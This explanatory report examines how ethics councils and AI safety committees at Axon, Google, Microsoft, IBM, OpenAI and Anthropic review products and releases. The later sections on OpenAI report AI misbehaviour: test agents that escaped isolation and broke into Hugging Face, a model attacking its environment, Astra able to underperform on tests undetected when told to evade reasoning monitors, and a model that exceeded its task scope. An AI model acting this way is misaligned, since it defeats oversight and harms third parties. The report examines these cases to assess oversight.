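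## Which decisions reach the committee: ethics councils at technology companies

A technology company largely determines what its ethics council reviews. If it wants to sell police a camera that recognizes faces, it can usually decide for itself whether to ask the council. A university researcher who wants to test a drug on patients, by contrast, must usually submit the study to a review board and wait for its approval.

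### How a product gets onto the agenda

Let c be the share of a company's dangerous products that reach its council. Let d again be the chance that the council detects the danger, and a the chance that it then acts. The council objects to a share c × d × a of the company's dangerous products. Suppose an expert council detects 90% of the dangers it reviews and acts on 90% of those, but sees only one dangerous product in ten. It objects to about 8% of the company's dangerous products. Suppose a mediocre council sees all of them, but detects only half the dangers and acts on half of those. It objects to 25%. If the council can only advise, the company may still ignore its objections.

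A company can decide in advance which products need review, such as all those that use face recognition, or let managers judge each case. A manager who is behind schedule may be tempted to decide that a product raises no ethical question. Some councils can also choose their own subjects or hear from worried employees, but they can't review a product unless somebody tells them it exists.

The timing of the review also affects whether management takes the council's advice. Suppose an engineer can add a safeguard to a design for $50,000, but adding it once the factory is running would cost $5 million. If management thinks the safeguard is worth $1 million, it will accept the council's advice to add it at the design stage but reject the same advice after production starts.

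An outside advisory council usually meets a few times a year and discusses what the company brings to it. A company with an internal review board, made up of its own employees, can require the board's approval before launching a product or going ahead with a sale.

### Axon and face recognition

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and is the largest American producer of police body cameras, set up an outside board in 2018 to advise it on artificial intelligence in policing. Axon chose the first members, who then suggested and approved others. The company promised to let the board discuss any new police technology with "substantial ethical risks", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). But Axon decided which products had such risks, and the board had no power to approve or forbid those products.

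A coalition of civil rights groups urged Axon's ethics board to review all of the company's digital products, including the database where police forces store evidence. The members decided they lacked the time and expertise to do so. They held two full meetings a year. Axon briefed them on its latest Taser and body camera, but they did not discuss either in detail. They concentrated on artificial intelligence that Axon was developing or considering.

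At first, Axon's presentations took up much of each meeting and left little time for discussion. In one case, members learned about a product shortly before the meeting to discuss it. After they complained, Axon scheduled meetings to fit its development timetable and sent out briefings beforehand. It also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a New York University centre directed by Barry Friedman, a law professor and board member. The centre began drafting the board's agendas.

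Axon's employees could raise concerns with a designated board member, or with a colleague outside the artificial intelligence team's chain of command. The board could therefore learn about a product even if the managers responsible for it did not want a review. The board's members reported that Axon had never refused them information they requested.

Face recognition took up more of the board's time than any other technology. In June 2019, after a year of work, the board concluded that face recognition was too unreliable to justify its use on body cameras, particularly because it made more mistakes with women and people of colour. The board asked Axon to commit not to develop products that match a face to a name, for either its cameras or its evidence database.

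Axon agreed the same day to keep the technology off its products, according to the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019). In a statement quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*, chief executive Rick Smith promised only that Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time".

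With this promise, Axon gave up a possible future product rather than one it was about to launch. The company had told the board that none of its staff were working on a product that used face matching, and cameras of the time lacked the battery life to scan faces throughout an officer's shift.

The board was not the only influence on Axon. Its rival Motorola Solutions can also add face recognition to body cameras but has chosen not to use it to proactively identify people, according to an Associated Press report in the Sentinel Colorado. A public backlash also helped push Axon and larger technology companies to stop selling face recognition to police, according to the same report. The board probably affected the timing and wording of Axon's promise, but the company might have held back without it.

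Some of the board's other effects are harder to check. Members signed agreements to keep products in development confidential, even if Axon later dropped them, so the board's greatest successes could be unknown outside the company. In 2022, several members named one product that Axon had withdrawn, a tool for collecting data from social media sites. They had just resigned in protest, so they had little reason to flatter the company.

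### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or robot. A Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A drone could carry the Taser closer without endangering an officer, which might save the person's life. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes what followed.

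With Axon's agreement, the members considered only this use, which they found the most persuasive. They spent more than a year designing a trial with strict safeguards. A supervisor would have to unlock the weapon, and a human would then have to decide each shot. Police forces would need permission from elected lawmakers and would have to publish video of each use of the weapon.

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even this trial. The minority thought the safeguards were good enough to justify trying to reduce police shootings, which killed more than a thousand people a year in the United States. The majority doubted that police forces would obey the rules. They also expected that a successful trial with a carefully chosen force would lead to sales to many less careful forces among the 18,000 in the country.

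Less than three weeks later, before the board had explained its reasons to Axon, the company announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings in schools. A gunman had just killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon suggested keeping drones in school ceilings, where a remote operator could launch them using the school's cameras.

The board had briefly discussed using the drone in schools but had never evaluated the idea or proposed safeguards for it. Members doubted it would work, because many gunmen wear body armour and closed doors would block a drone. They also worried that schools would use the cameras to punish pupils for minor misbehaviour.

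Axon told the members shortly before the announcement. Friedman said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Four days after the announcement, nine of the twelve members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they accepted that Axon had been free to reject their advice, as it had done before, but objected that it had broken its promise to consult them.

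Smith rejected the charge that Axon was exploiting the shootings. He argued that the drone might save lives and that the public should discuss the idea, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He could also have pointed to the wording of Axon's promise, which was to discuss risky products with the board before launching them, not specifically before announcing them. That is a poor defence, since an announcement can commit a company to a product, but a more precise rule would have removed it.

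The board's vote did not stop Axon from announcing the project, but Axon paused it after the resignations. The dispute also shows a drawback of reviewing one narrow use at a time. The members had spent a year reviewing drones meant to replace police guns, and Axon then promoted the same weapon for schools, where it raised different questions. A rule requiring a new review whenever the intended use changed would have covered the school plan, if Axon had followed it.

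### Axon's new council

In September 2022 Axon introduced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, made up of academics and community leaders. Axon calls it independent, but according to The Markup, an Axon executive vice president led it. The old board's reports and other mentions of it appeared to have disappeared from the company's website.

The new council comments on a limited number of early-stage products each year, not the complete range, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. Early review is an improvement if the company chooses the right products. However, Axon did not directly answer when The Markup asked whether the council was advising it on armed drones. In 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker, and said it was still exploring armed drones. It had no Taser drone for sale at the time.

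Axon returned to face recognition in December 2025, when about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras that could recognize some 7,000 people on police watch lists. The officers would not learn of matches during their shifts, because the police planned to analyse the results later at the station. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, described the test as research, not a launch, and said the technology had become much more accurate.

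Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights" from the new council, but he did not say what the council had advised or whether it supported the test. Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon should publish its evidence that the technology had improved, and that police forces and their suppliers should not make this decision alone. Axon kept its 2019 promise for six years, although the board that had asked for it existed for only about the first three. The promise is best described as a delay, which Axon ended without publishing an outside council's assessment of whether the original objections still held.

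### Google's two outside panels

In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Thousands of employees and outsiders objected to the choice of Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another appointee declined to serve. Google cancelled the council in early April, before it met.

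The council gave no advice, so its history does not show whether Google would have listened. Google had given it no power to stop a product and had planned only a few meetings a year, so even without the dispute over its members, the council could have examined only a small part of the company's work. The Times-Republican's *Real or artificial?* (2019) reported that some sceptics saw such efforts as "mere window dressing".

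DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company that Google had bought, gave an earlier panel much better access. In 2016 it appointed unpaid independent reviewers to examine its health business, which had made an app to warn hospital doctors about patients with kidney injuries. The reviewers could question staff, pay outside experts to investigate, and publish their own findings. They did not have to sign confidentiality agreements.

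But DeepMind had already agreed to receive identifiable patient records from the Royal Free, a London hospital group, before it appointed the reviewers. In 2017 the British data protection regulator found that the Royal Free had broken the law when it shared the records. The reviewers could criticize DeepMind's handling of the agreement and press for changes, but they were appointed too late to prevent it.

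The reviewers published annual reports in 2017 and 2018, and asked DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its relationship with Google. In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the team behind the app would move to Google. The panel's work ended with the reorganization. The reviewers had examined DeepMind's contracts and computer security, but they had no power over how close Google would come to the health business, which was the decision that worried many patients most.

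### OpenAI's Expert Council

OpenAI introduced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. Its members are outside researchers and clinicians who study subjects such as mental health and child development. They advise on how the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, should behave in sensitive conversations and how to protect young users. OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the council would advise on products, research and policy, but that the company would remain accountable for the decisions.

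OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) reports that, before formally setting up the council, the company asked individual members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress. It says their comments made the messages more caring and respectful. This account rests on OpenAI's word, and the advice concerned how to build a feature the company already wanted.

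The council faced a harder test over a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the plan on X without first telling his staff. This was the same month that the company introduced the council, so the public heard of the plan before the council gave its verdict.

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find ways around the age limit. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

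OpenAI continued to work on the feature despite these objections, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI later postponed the launch indefinitely but said the feature was still coming.

The council may have contributed to the delay, but OpenAI had another strong reason to wait. At one point its software for estimating users' ages mistook about 12% of minors for adults. OpenAI had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have given about 12 million of them access to erotic conversations. This supported the council's warning about children, but OpenAI's engineers could have found the problem without a council. Even a perfect age check would not address the council's warning that adults might become dependent. If OpenAI launches the feature once the age check improves,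 it will have rejected that part of the advice.

### Internal boards at Google, Microsoft and IBM

By 2018 Google, Microsoft and IBM had set up internal committees to review new services. A Reuters investigation, republished by Euronews as *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), described several projects that these committees had refused or changed.

In September 2020 a financial company asked Google's cloud computing business to help it use artificial intelligence to decide who should get a loan. Google expected the market for such work to be worth billions of dollars a year. A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers reviewed the proposed deal. The members feared the system would learn from past discrimination and repeat it, and in October they voted unanimously against the project.

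The committee also decided to decline all deals involving creditworthiness until researchers had found better ways to prevent bias. This probably discouraged sales staff from submitting similar deals, since they could expect the committee to decline them.

Google's most senior ethics panel, made up of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, held back new services designed to read people's emotions, partly because the same expression can mean different things in different cultures. But since 2015, before it had these ethics committees, Google had been selling a service that sorted photographs of faces by emotion. A second committee, in the cloud business, did not start reviewing that service until 2021. If a committee reviews only new products, an older product with the same problem can stay on sale for years after the company has recognized it.

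Microsoft's committee changed a product instead of refusing it. The company had developed software that could copy a person's voice from a short recording. The software could help people who had lost their speech, but it could also let someone fake a politician's words. A panel of specialists in fields such as human rights and engineering debated it for more than two years and consulted Microsoft's president. Microsoft released the software in February 2021, but it required proof that the speaker had consented, and a specially trained team had to approve each purchase.

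Early in the pandemic, a client asked IBM for face recognition that could detect fevers and masks. A board of about 20 IBM department heads declined the request because staff could do the checks by hand with less intrusion on privacy. Six months later, IBM announced that it was discontinuing its face recognition service. The board may have foreseen this change of policy or helped to cause it. But if IBM was already losing interest in the business, it gave up little by refusing.

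| Company | Proposal | Committee's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Help a client decide who gets a loan | Refused unanimously | Google declined the deal and others like it |
| Google | New services that read emotions | Held back | Google blocked the new features |
| Microsoft | Software that copies a voice | Approved with conditions | Microsoft released it after more than two years |
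| IBM | Face recognition for fevers and masks | Refused | IBM declined the request |

All four accounts rest mainly on interviews with the companies' own ethics chiefs, some of whom sat on the committees. Microsoft's restrictions and IBM's withdrawal from face recognition were public, but outsiders could not read the minutes or check what would have happened without a committee. The companies also had an interest in describing cases that made them look responsible. Reuters did not report how many proposals the committees had approved, so readers cannot calculate a refusal rate from these examples.

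Even so, these accounts contain clearer refusals than the histories of the outside councils do. The committees examined deals and products before the company had publicly committed to them, and a refusal was enough to stop the work. Google's loan decision is the strongest example, because the company gave up an identifiable client in a market it wanted to enter.

These committees included managers and top executives, so they could stop a sales team or a product manager without opposing the company's leaders. A chief executive might welcome a committee that prevents a subordinate from making an embarrassing deal. No committee reportedly overruled the chief executive in any of the four cases, so the accounts are weak evidence of what would happen if one tried.

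Campaigners told Reuters that companies should not make such decisions alone. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe said that transparent and independent company committees might be better than any other solution, but that he did not think they were realistic. The companies replied that acting responsibly was in their financial interest and that they would welcome clear regulation.

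Microsoft has tried to make what its committee reviews depend less on a manager's discretion. Its rules require employees to report a planned use of artificial intelligence if it could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, injure them physically or psychologically, or threaten human rights. The company's transparency reports include counts of these "sensitive uses" cases. A high count suggests that employees know about the rule, but it doesn't show how many risky projects they failed to report or how often a review changed a product. To show both, Microsoft would have to publish the outcome of every case and let an outsider check a sample of projects that nobody had referred.

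### The employees who raise the questions

Internal review depends on employees who notice a problem and are willing to report it. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed people responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. They describe three beliefs that shape this work: that talented engineers can recognize and solve ethical problems themselves, that better technology will fix the harm technology causes, and that a company can do only as much for ethics as the market allows.

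Each of these beliefs can limit what reaches the committee. An engineer who trusts his own judgement may not refer a product to it. A team that regards bias as a technical fault may report the error rate and never ask whether the company should build the product. And if everyone assumes that ethics must pay for itself, employees may not bother to propose abandoning a profitable product.

Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Their companies had ethics policies, but these often had little to do with what product teams did. The workers struggled to get attention because their colleagues cared most about launching products on time. Companies rewarded measurable results, and the workers found ethical improvements hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations also separated the workers from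 colleagues who told them about new products and trusted their advice.

These obstacles would reduce c, the share of dangerous products that reach a committee, even if the committee had full power to refuse them. Ali and colleagues also found that workers took a personal risk when they raised ethical problems, especially workers from marginalized groups. Delaying a launch may annoy a manager who influences the worker's next promotion, and workers rarely have to explain why they said nothing.

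Both studies rely on interviews with ethics workers, who may blame the company for failures that a product manager would explain differently. Neither measured how many products went unreviewed or compared companies with different rules. But the workers' accounts help explain why Axon's board wanted employees to be able to approach one of its members directly. They also suggest that a company should make referral routine for every product, so that no employee has to call a colleague's project unethical to get it reviewed.

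## Power to delay a release: safety committees at AI developers

Before an AI developer releases a powerful new model, its staff usually test whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A committee may then study the results and decide whether the release can go ahead. Some developers' safety committees can make the company wait, whereas an advisory ethics council can only object. OpenAI's committee is the best documented of those that can delay a release, because state officials wrote its powers into formal agreements and its chair has described some of its work under oath.

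### A joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI shared an earlier review body, the Deployment Safety Board, with Microsoft, its main early investor. The two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021, according to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or later used in a product. Their staff prepared detailed documents for the board, which reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

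But in 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had cleared it. The users did not know, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes a New Yorker investigation. OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test.

Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* reports that the chatbot told one user she was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should fix it completely or remove it. A review might have caught the problem, but people in the United States encountered the same hostility when they tried the chatbot in early 2023, so the extra months had not fixed it.

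In 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the episode in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. She said the model itself had not posed a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

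OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. Altman did not tell them about the Indian test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In the winter of 2022 he also told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one.

A committee shared by two companies restrains them only if neither can go ahead without the other. The joint board's basic weakness was that Microsoft already had the model and could release it to users without waiting for permission.

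### Conflicting accounts of GPT-4 Turbo

A separate dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, later testified by video in Musk's lawsuit. She said Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, Futurism's *Under Oath* reports. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* cites The New Yorker for the model's name. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the board reviewed the model, according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*.

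Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended instead that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit organizations, to assume that this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer did not know what had happened, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. Murati had been involved, so her version is better evidence. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the lawsuit was about OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict does not settle who was right about the review.

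If Murati's account is correct, the board reviewed the model only because she checked what another executive had told her. An automatic review of every new model would not have depended on her suspicion.

### From giving advice to halting a release

In May 2024 OpenAI's directors formed a Safety and Security Committee that could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) named nine members. Four were directors, including Altman, the chief executive, and five were employees, among them the chief scientist and the head of security. Six of the nine therefore worked for the company. A tenth member, the retired general Paul Nakasone, joined in June when he became a director.

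The committee spent its first ninety days reviewing OpenAI's safety procedures, and one of its recommendations was that it become independent. OpenAI adopted this recommendation in September, according to *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman and the five employees left the committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Nakasone; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

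The committee, along with the full board, also gained the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Management no longer had a seat on the committee but still supplied most of its information. The company's leaders would brief the committee on the tests of each major model, and it would hear regularly from the safety teams.

OpenAI could have reversed these changes at any time. That became harder in October 2025, when it reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that regard the reorganization as a loss for the public, counts twenty concessions.

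Under the agreements, OpenAI's original nonprofit keeps control of the company and appoints its directors. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and security in model development and release, and it can require the company to add safeguards or halt a release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that highly capable AI benefits everyone, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. The charters of most large American banks' risk committees contain no such duty.

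The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the safety information it receives. Kolter said the agreements mostly confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. Not For Private Gain points out that outsiders therefore do not know which decisions the committee can block. It asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

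### Two formal requests for delay

When O'Brien asked Kolter in late 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, he declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) courtroom report for The Verge. He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody at the company had resisted.

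Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that a safety committee at an AI developer has constrained its company. Both he and OpenAI, which was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its mission, had an interest in showing that the committee was effective. But he was under oath and gave a specific number of events, which could be checked against the company's records.

However, Kolter did not identify the models, and the public does not know when the committee asked for the delays, how long they lasted or what worried the members. Waiting two days for a missing test result would be different from spending three months rebuilding a safeguard. The company may have agreed readily because it respects the committee, or because the delays caused it little inconvenience.

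The number of releases the committee reviewed is also missing. Formal delays would make up 10% of its decisions if it had reviewed 20 releases by then, but only 2% if it had reviewed 100. The lower figure is close to the rate at which directors of Israeli state companies voted at least partly against their chief executives.

The requests for data may have had more influence than the formal delays. Suppose the committee holds up a model for two weeks because nobody has tested whether it can help plan a cyberattack. The company will probably run that test earlier on the next model, so that model can come out on schedule. The committee would have changed how the company works, but it would seem less active if judged by the number of delays.

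### Directors with two roles

Most of the committee's members have duties to both the nonprofit and the company. When the attorneys general approved the reorganization, Kolter was the only director who served on the nonprofit's board alone. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to add a second such director. In July 2026 it appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on both boards. Not For Private Gain notes that Vélez and Vince also run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

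OpenAI met the requirement in September, about six weeks before the deadline, when Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. While at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop a widely used method of training models with human feedback. He later founded a research centre that studied whether models might threaten the people who build them. The campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* calls his appointment the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

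The change was larger within the committee. If its other members stayed, the share of members without a seat on the company's board rose from one in four to two in five. They would still be a minority if the committee ever had to vote against the company's wishes.

The agreements try to address this conflict by requiring the company's directors to ignore profit when they decide about safety. It is uncertain how well people can do that, particularly when they have money at stake. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the agreements. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also owned shares. The contract was not a decision about releasing a model, so it does not show that D'Angelo's judgement on safety suffered. But delaying a model could reduce demand for a supplier's products, so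 a committee member would do better not to own shares in the supplier.

None of the committee's members is an OpenAI employee, so it passes the usual test of formal independence. It does worse on co-option, because Kolter, Nakasone, Seligman and Christiano all became directors while Altman was chief executive. Co-option is a crude measure here, since an executive looking for a compliant director would be unlikely to choose Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

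Christiano also wrote that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the other members took the risks seriously. He asked the public to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Outsiders could not verify much of the committee's own work, because its proceedings are secret.

### A committee without known staff

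The members are part-time directors with other work, so they need people to read test results and question engineers for them. The Not For Private Gain campaign found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone for this, although the nonprofit has hired staff to run its grant programmes. The agreements require the company to supply the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, one of the groups behind the campaign, had said in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

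OpenAI argues that the committee can draw on the company's own experts. According to Lopatto and Field, Kolter testified that about 200 people at the company worked on safety, in teams that test models, build safeguards and investigate problems. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit makes grants. Not For Private Gain objects that this overlooks the nonprofit's duty to supervise the company.

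These 200 people know far more about the models than a few assistants to the committee could, but the company's executives decide their pay, their promotions and whether their teams continue to exist. A bank's chief risk officer at least reports to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the most serious risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed.

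In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies, they wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly. They denied leaking information to the press or dealing improperly with outsiders. They said one of them had opened an executive's sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. This is only their side. But even if the company had good grounds for the dismissals, other employees may hesitate to take bad news to the committee, which has few other ways to hear it.

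The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that the company began in November with four organizations that study AI models. Their access appeared much more restricted than Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Outside evaluators could still help the committee a great deal if they reported to it directly, because it would learn of problems without relying on managers or on employees who fear for their jobs.

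### Before the Hugging Face incident

A committee that focuses on releases can miss dangers that arise earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could attack computer systems. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible.

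Not For Private Gain describes several warnings that OpenAI's employees had received, drawing on the company's technical report and statements by its staff. In May a team noticed that agents which should have been isolated were exchanging messages, but did not understand how serious this was. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.

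Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the break-in. The agreements cover the development of models as well as their release, so the tests were within the committee's remit. But that remit is not much use without a rule for when staff should call the committee. Somebody must ask for approval before the scheduled date of a launch, but engineers may see restarting a test after a server crash as routine maintenance.

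The incident is therefore poor evidence that the committee judged badly. The failure may have been that too few dangerous decisions reach the committee, which is a low c in the terms used earlier for technology companies' councils. If the members knew about the earlier escapes and let the tests continue, the committee failed to detect the danger or to act on it. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what it told the committee and when. It has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

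### The approval of Astra

The committee's next known decision concerned Astra, the most capable model OpenAI had released widely. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety rules. The company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

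On September 1 it confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model. In other tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer system instead of solving their task, the earlier model tried 56% of the time and Astra never did.

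OpenAI released Astra two days later. The committee has the final say on new models, including Astra, according to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It must therefore have approved the release or at least chosen not to stop it. Christiano joined on September 9 and had no part in the decision.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier model. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but when testers told Astra to evade them, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI judged that the model's better behaviour and the added safeguards outweighed this. Its two announcements do not mention the committee, so readers cannot tell whether the members pressed for the delays, asked for further safeguards or accepted what managers had already decided.

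The committee had little in OpenAI's own rules to measure Astra against. The company's main safety document, the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, did not set out the safeguards that a model with critical capabilities would need. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the document in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Not For Private Gain complains that the company was improvising Astra's safeguards when it needed them. The safeguards may still have been good, but it is easier to refuse a model that fails a standard written a year earlier than one whose builders are still writing the standard.

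*OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that by late September 2026, after Astra's release, OpenAI had decided not to release the next version because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Managers might have made that decision without pressure from the committee, since an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product.

### Who can overrule whom

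OpenAI's safety committee acts at the end of a longer process. First, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reviews whether a model's safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend that OpenAI release the model, test it further or strengthen its safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's safety committee oversees their decisions.

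The advisory group thus has expertise but no power over the leaders, and the committee that does have this power depends on others for expertise. The arrangement could work well if the committee always learned when the leaders rejected the group's advice. A rule that sent every such disagreement straight to Kolter would take little effort and would make it harder for executives to settle the matter quietly.

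Under the 2025 version of the safety policy at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were sufficient for release. The officer, company co-founder Jared Kaplan, also received employees' reports that the company was breaking the policy, and had to tell the board about serious breaches. A founder may find it easier than an ordinary employee to oppose the chief executive, but he also has a large financial interest in the company's success.

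Under the policy, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4, with stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. This shows that a developer may follow its own rules even when doing so is a burden, but not what would happen if the officer and the chief executive disagreed.

Anthropic's outside check is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who own no Anthropic shares. When Anthropic created the Trust in 2023, it gave the trustees power to choose a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Christiano was one of the first trustees and left in 2024 for a government job. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

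The Trust can influence a model's release only through the directors it has chosen, who could replace a chief executive who took too many risks. This deals with co-option more directly than OpenAI's arrangement does, because people outside management fill the board seats. But replacing a chief executive takes time, so the trustees could not use that power to stop a launch planned for the following week.

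Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on internal councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, which senior executives have led, reviews research and products against the company's principles. A second council, headed by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with the risks of very capable future systems. Under its 2025 safety framework, when a model reaches a warning level, at least one such council must approve the plan for dealing with the danger.

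| Body | Who sits on it | Who chooses them | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Safety leaders at the company | The company | The company's leaders |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | No executive, under the 2025 agreements |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | One senior employee | The company | Decides jointly with the chief executive |
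| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outsiders without shares | The trustees | A large majority of shareholders can change its rules |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Executives and other employees | The company | Google's top management |

OpenAI's committee is the only one of the five with both members from outside management and direct power over a release. It is also the only one whose chair has testified to using that power. The lawsuit may partly explain this, since a committee at another developer could have delayed models without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

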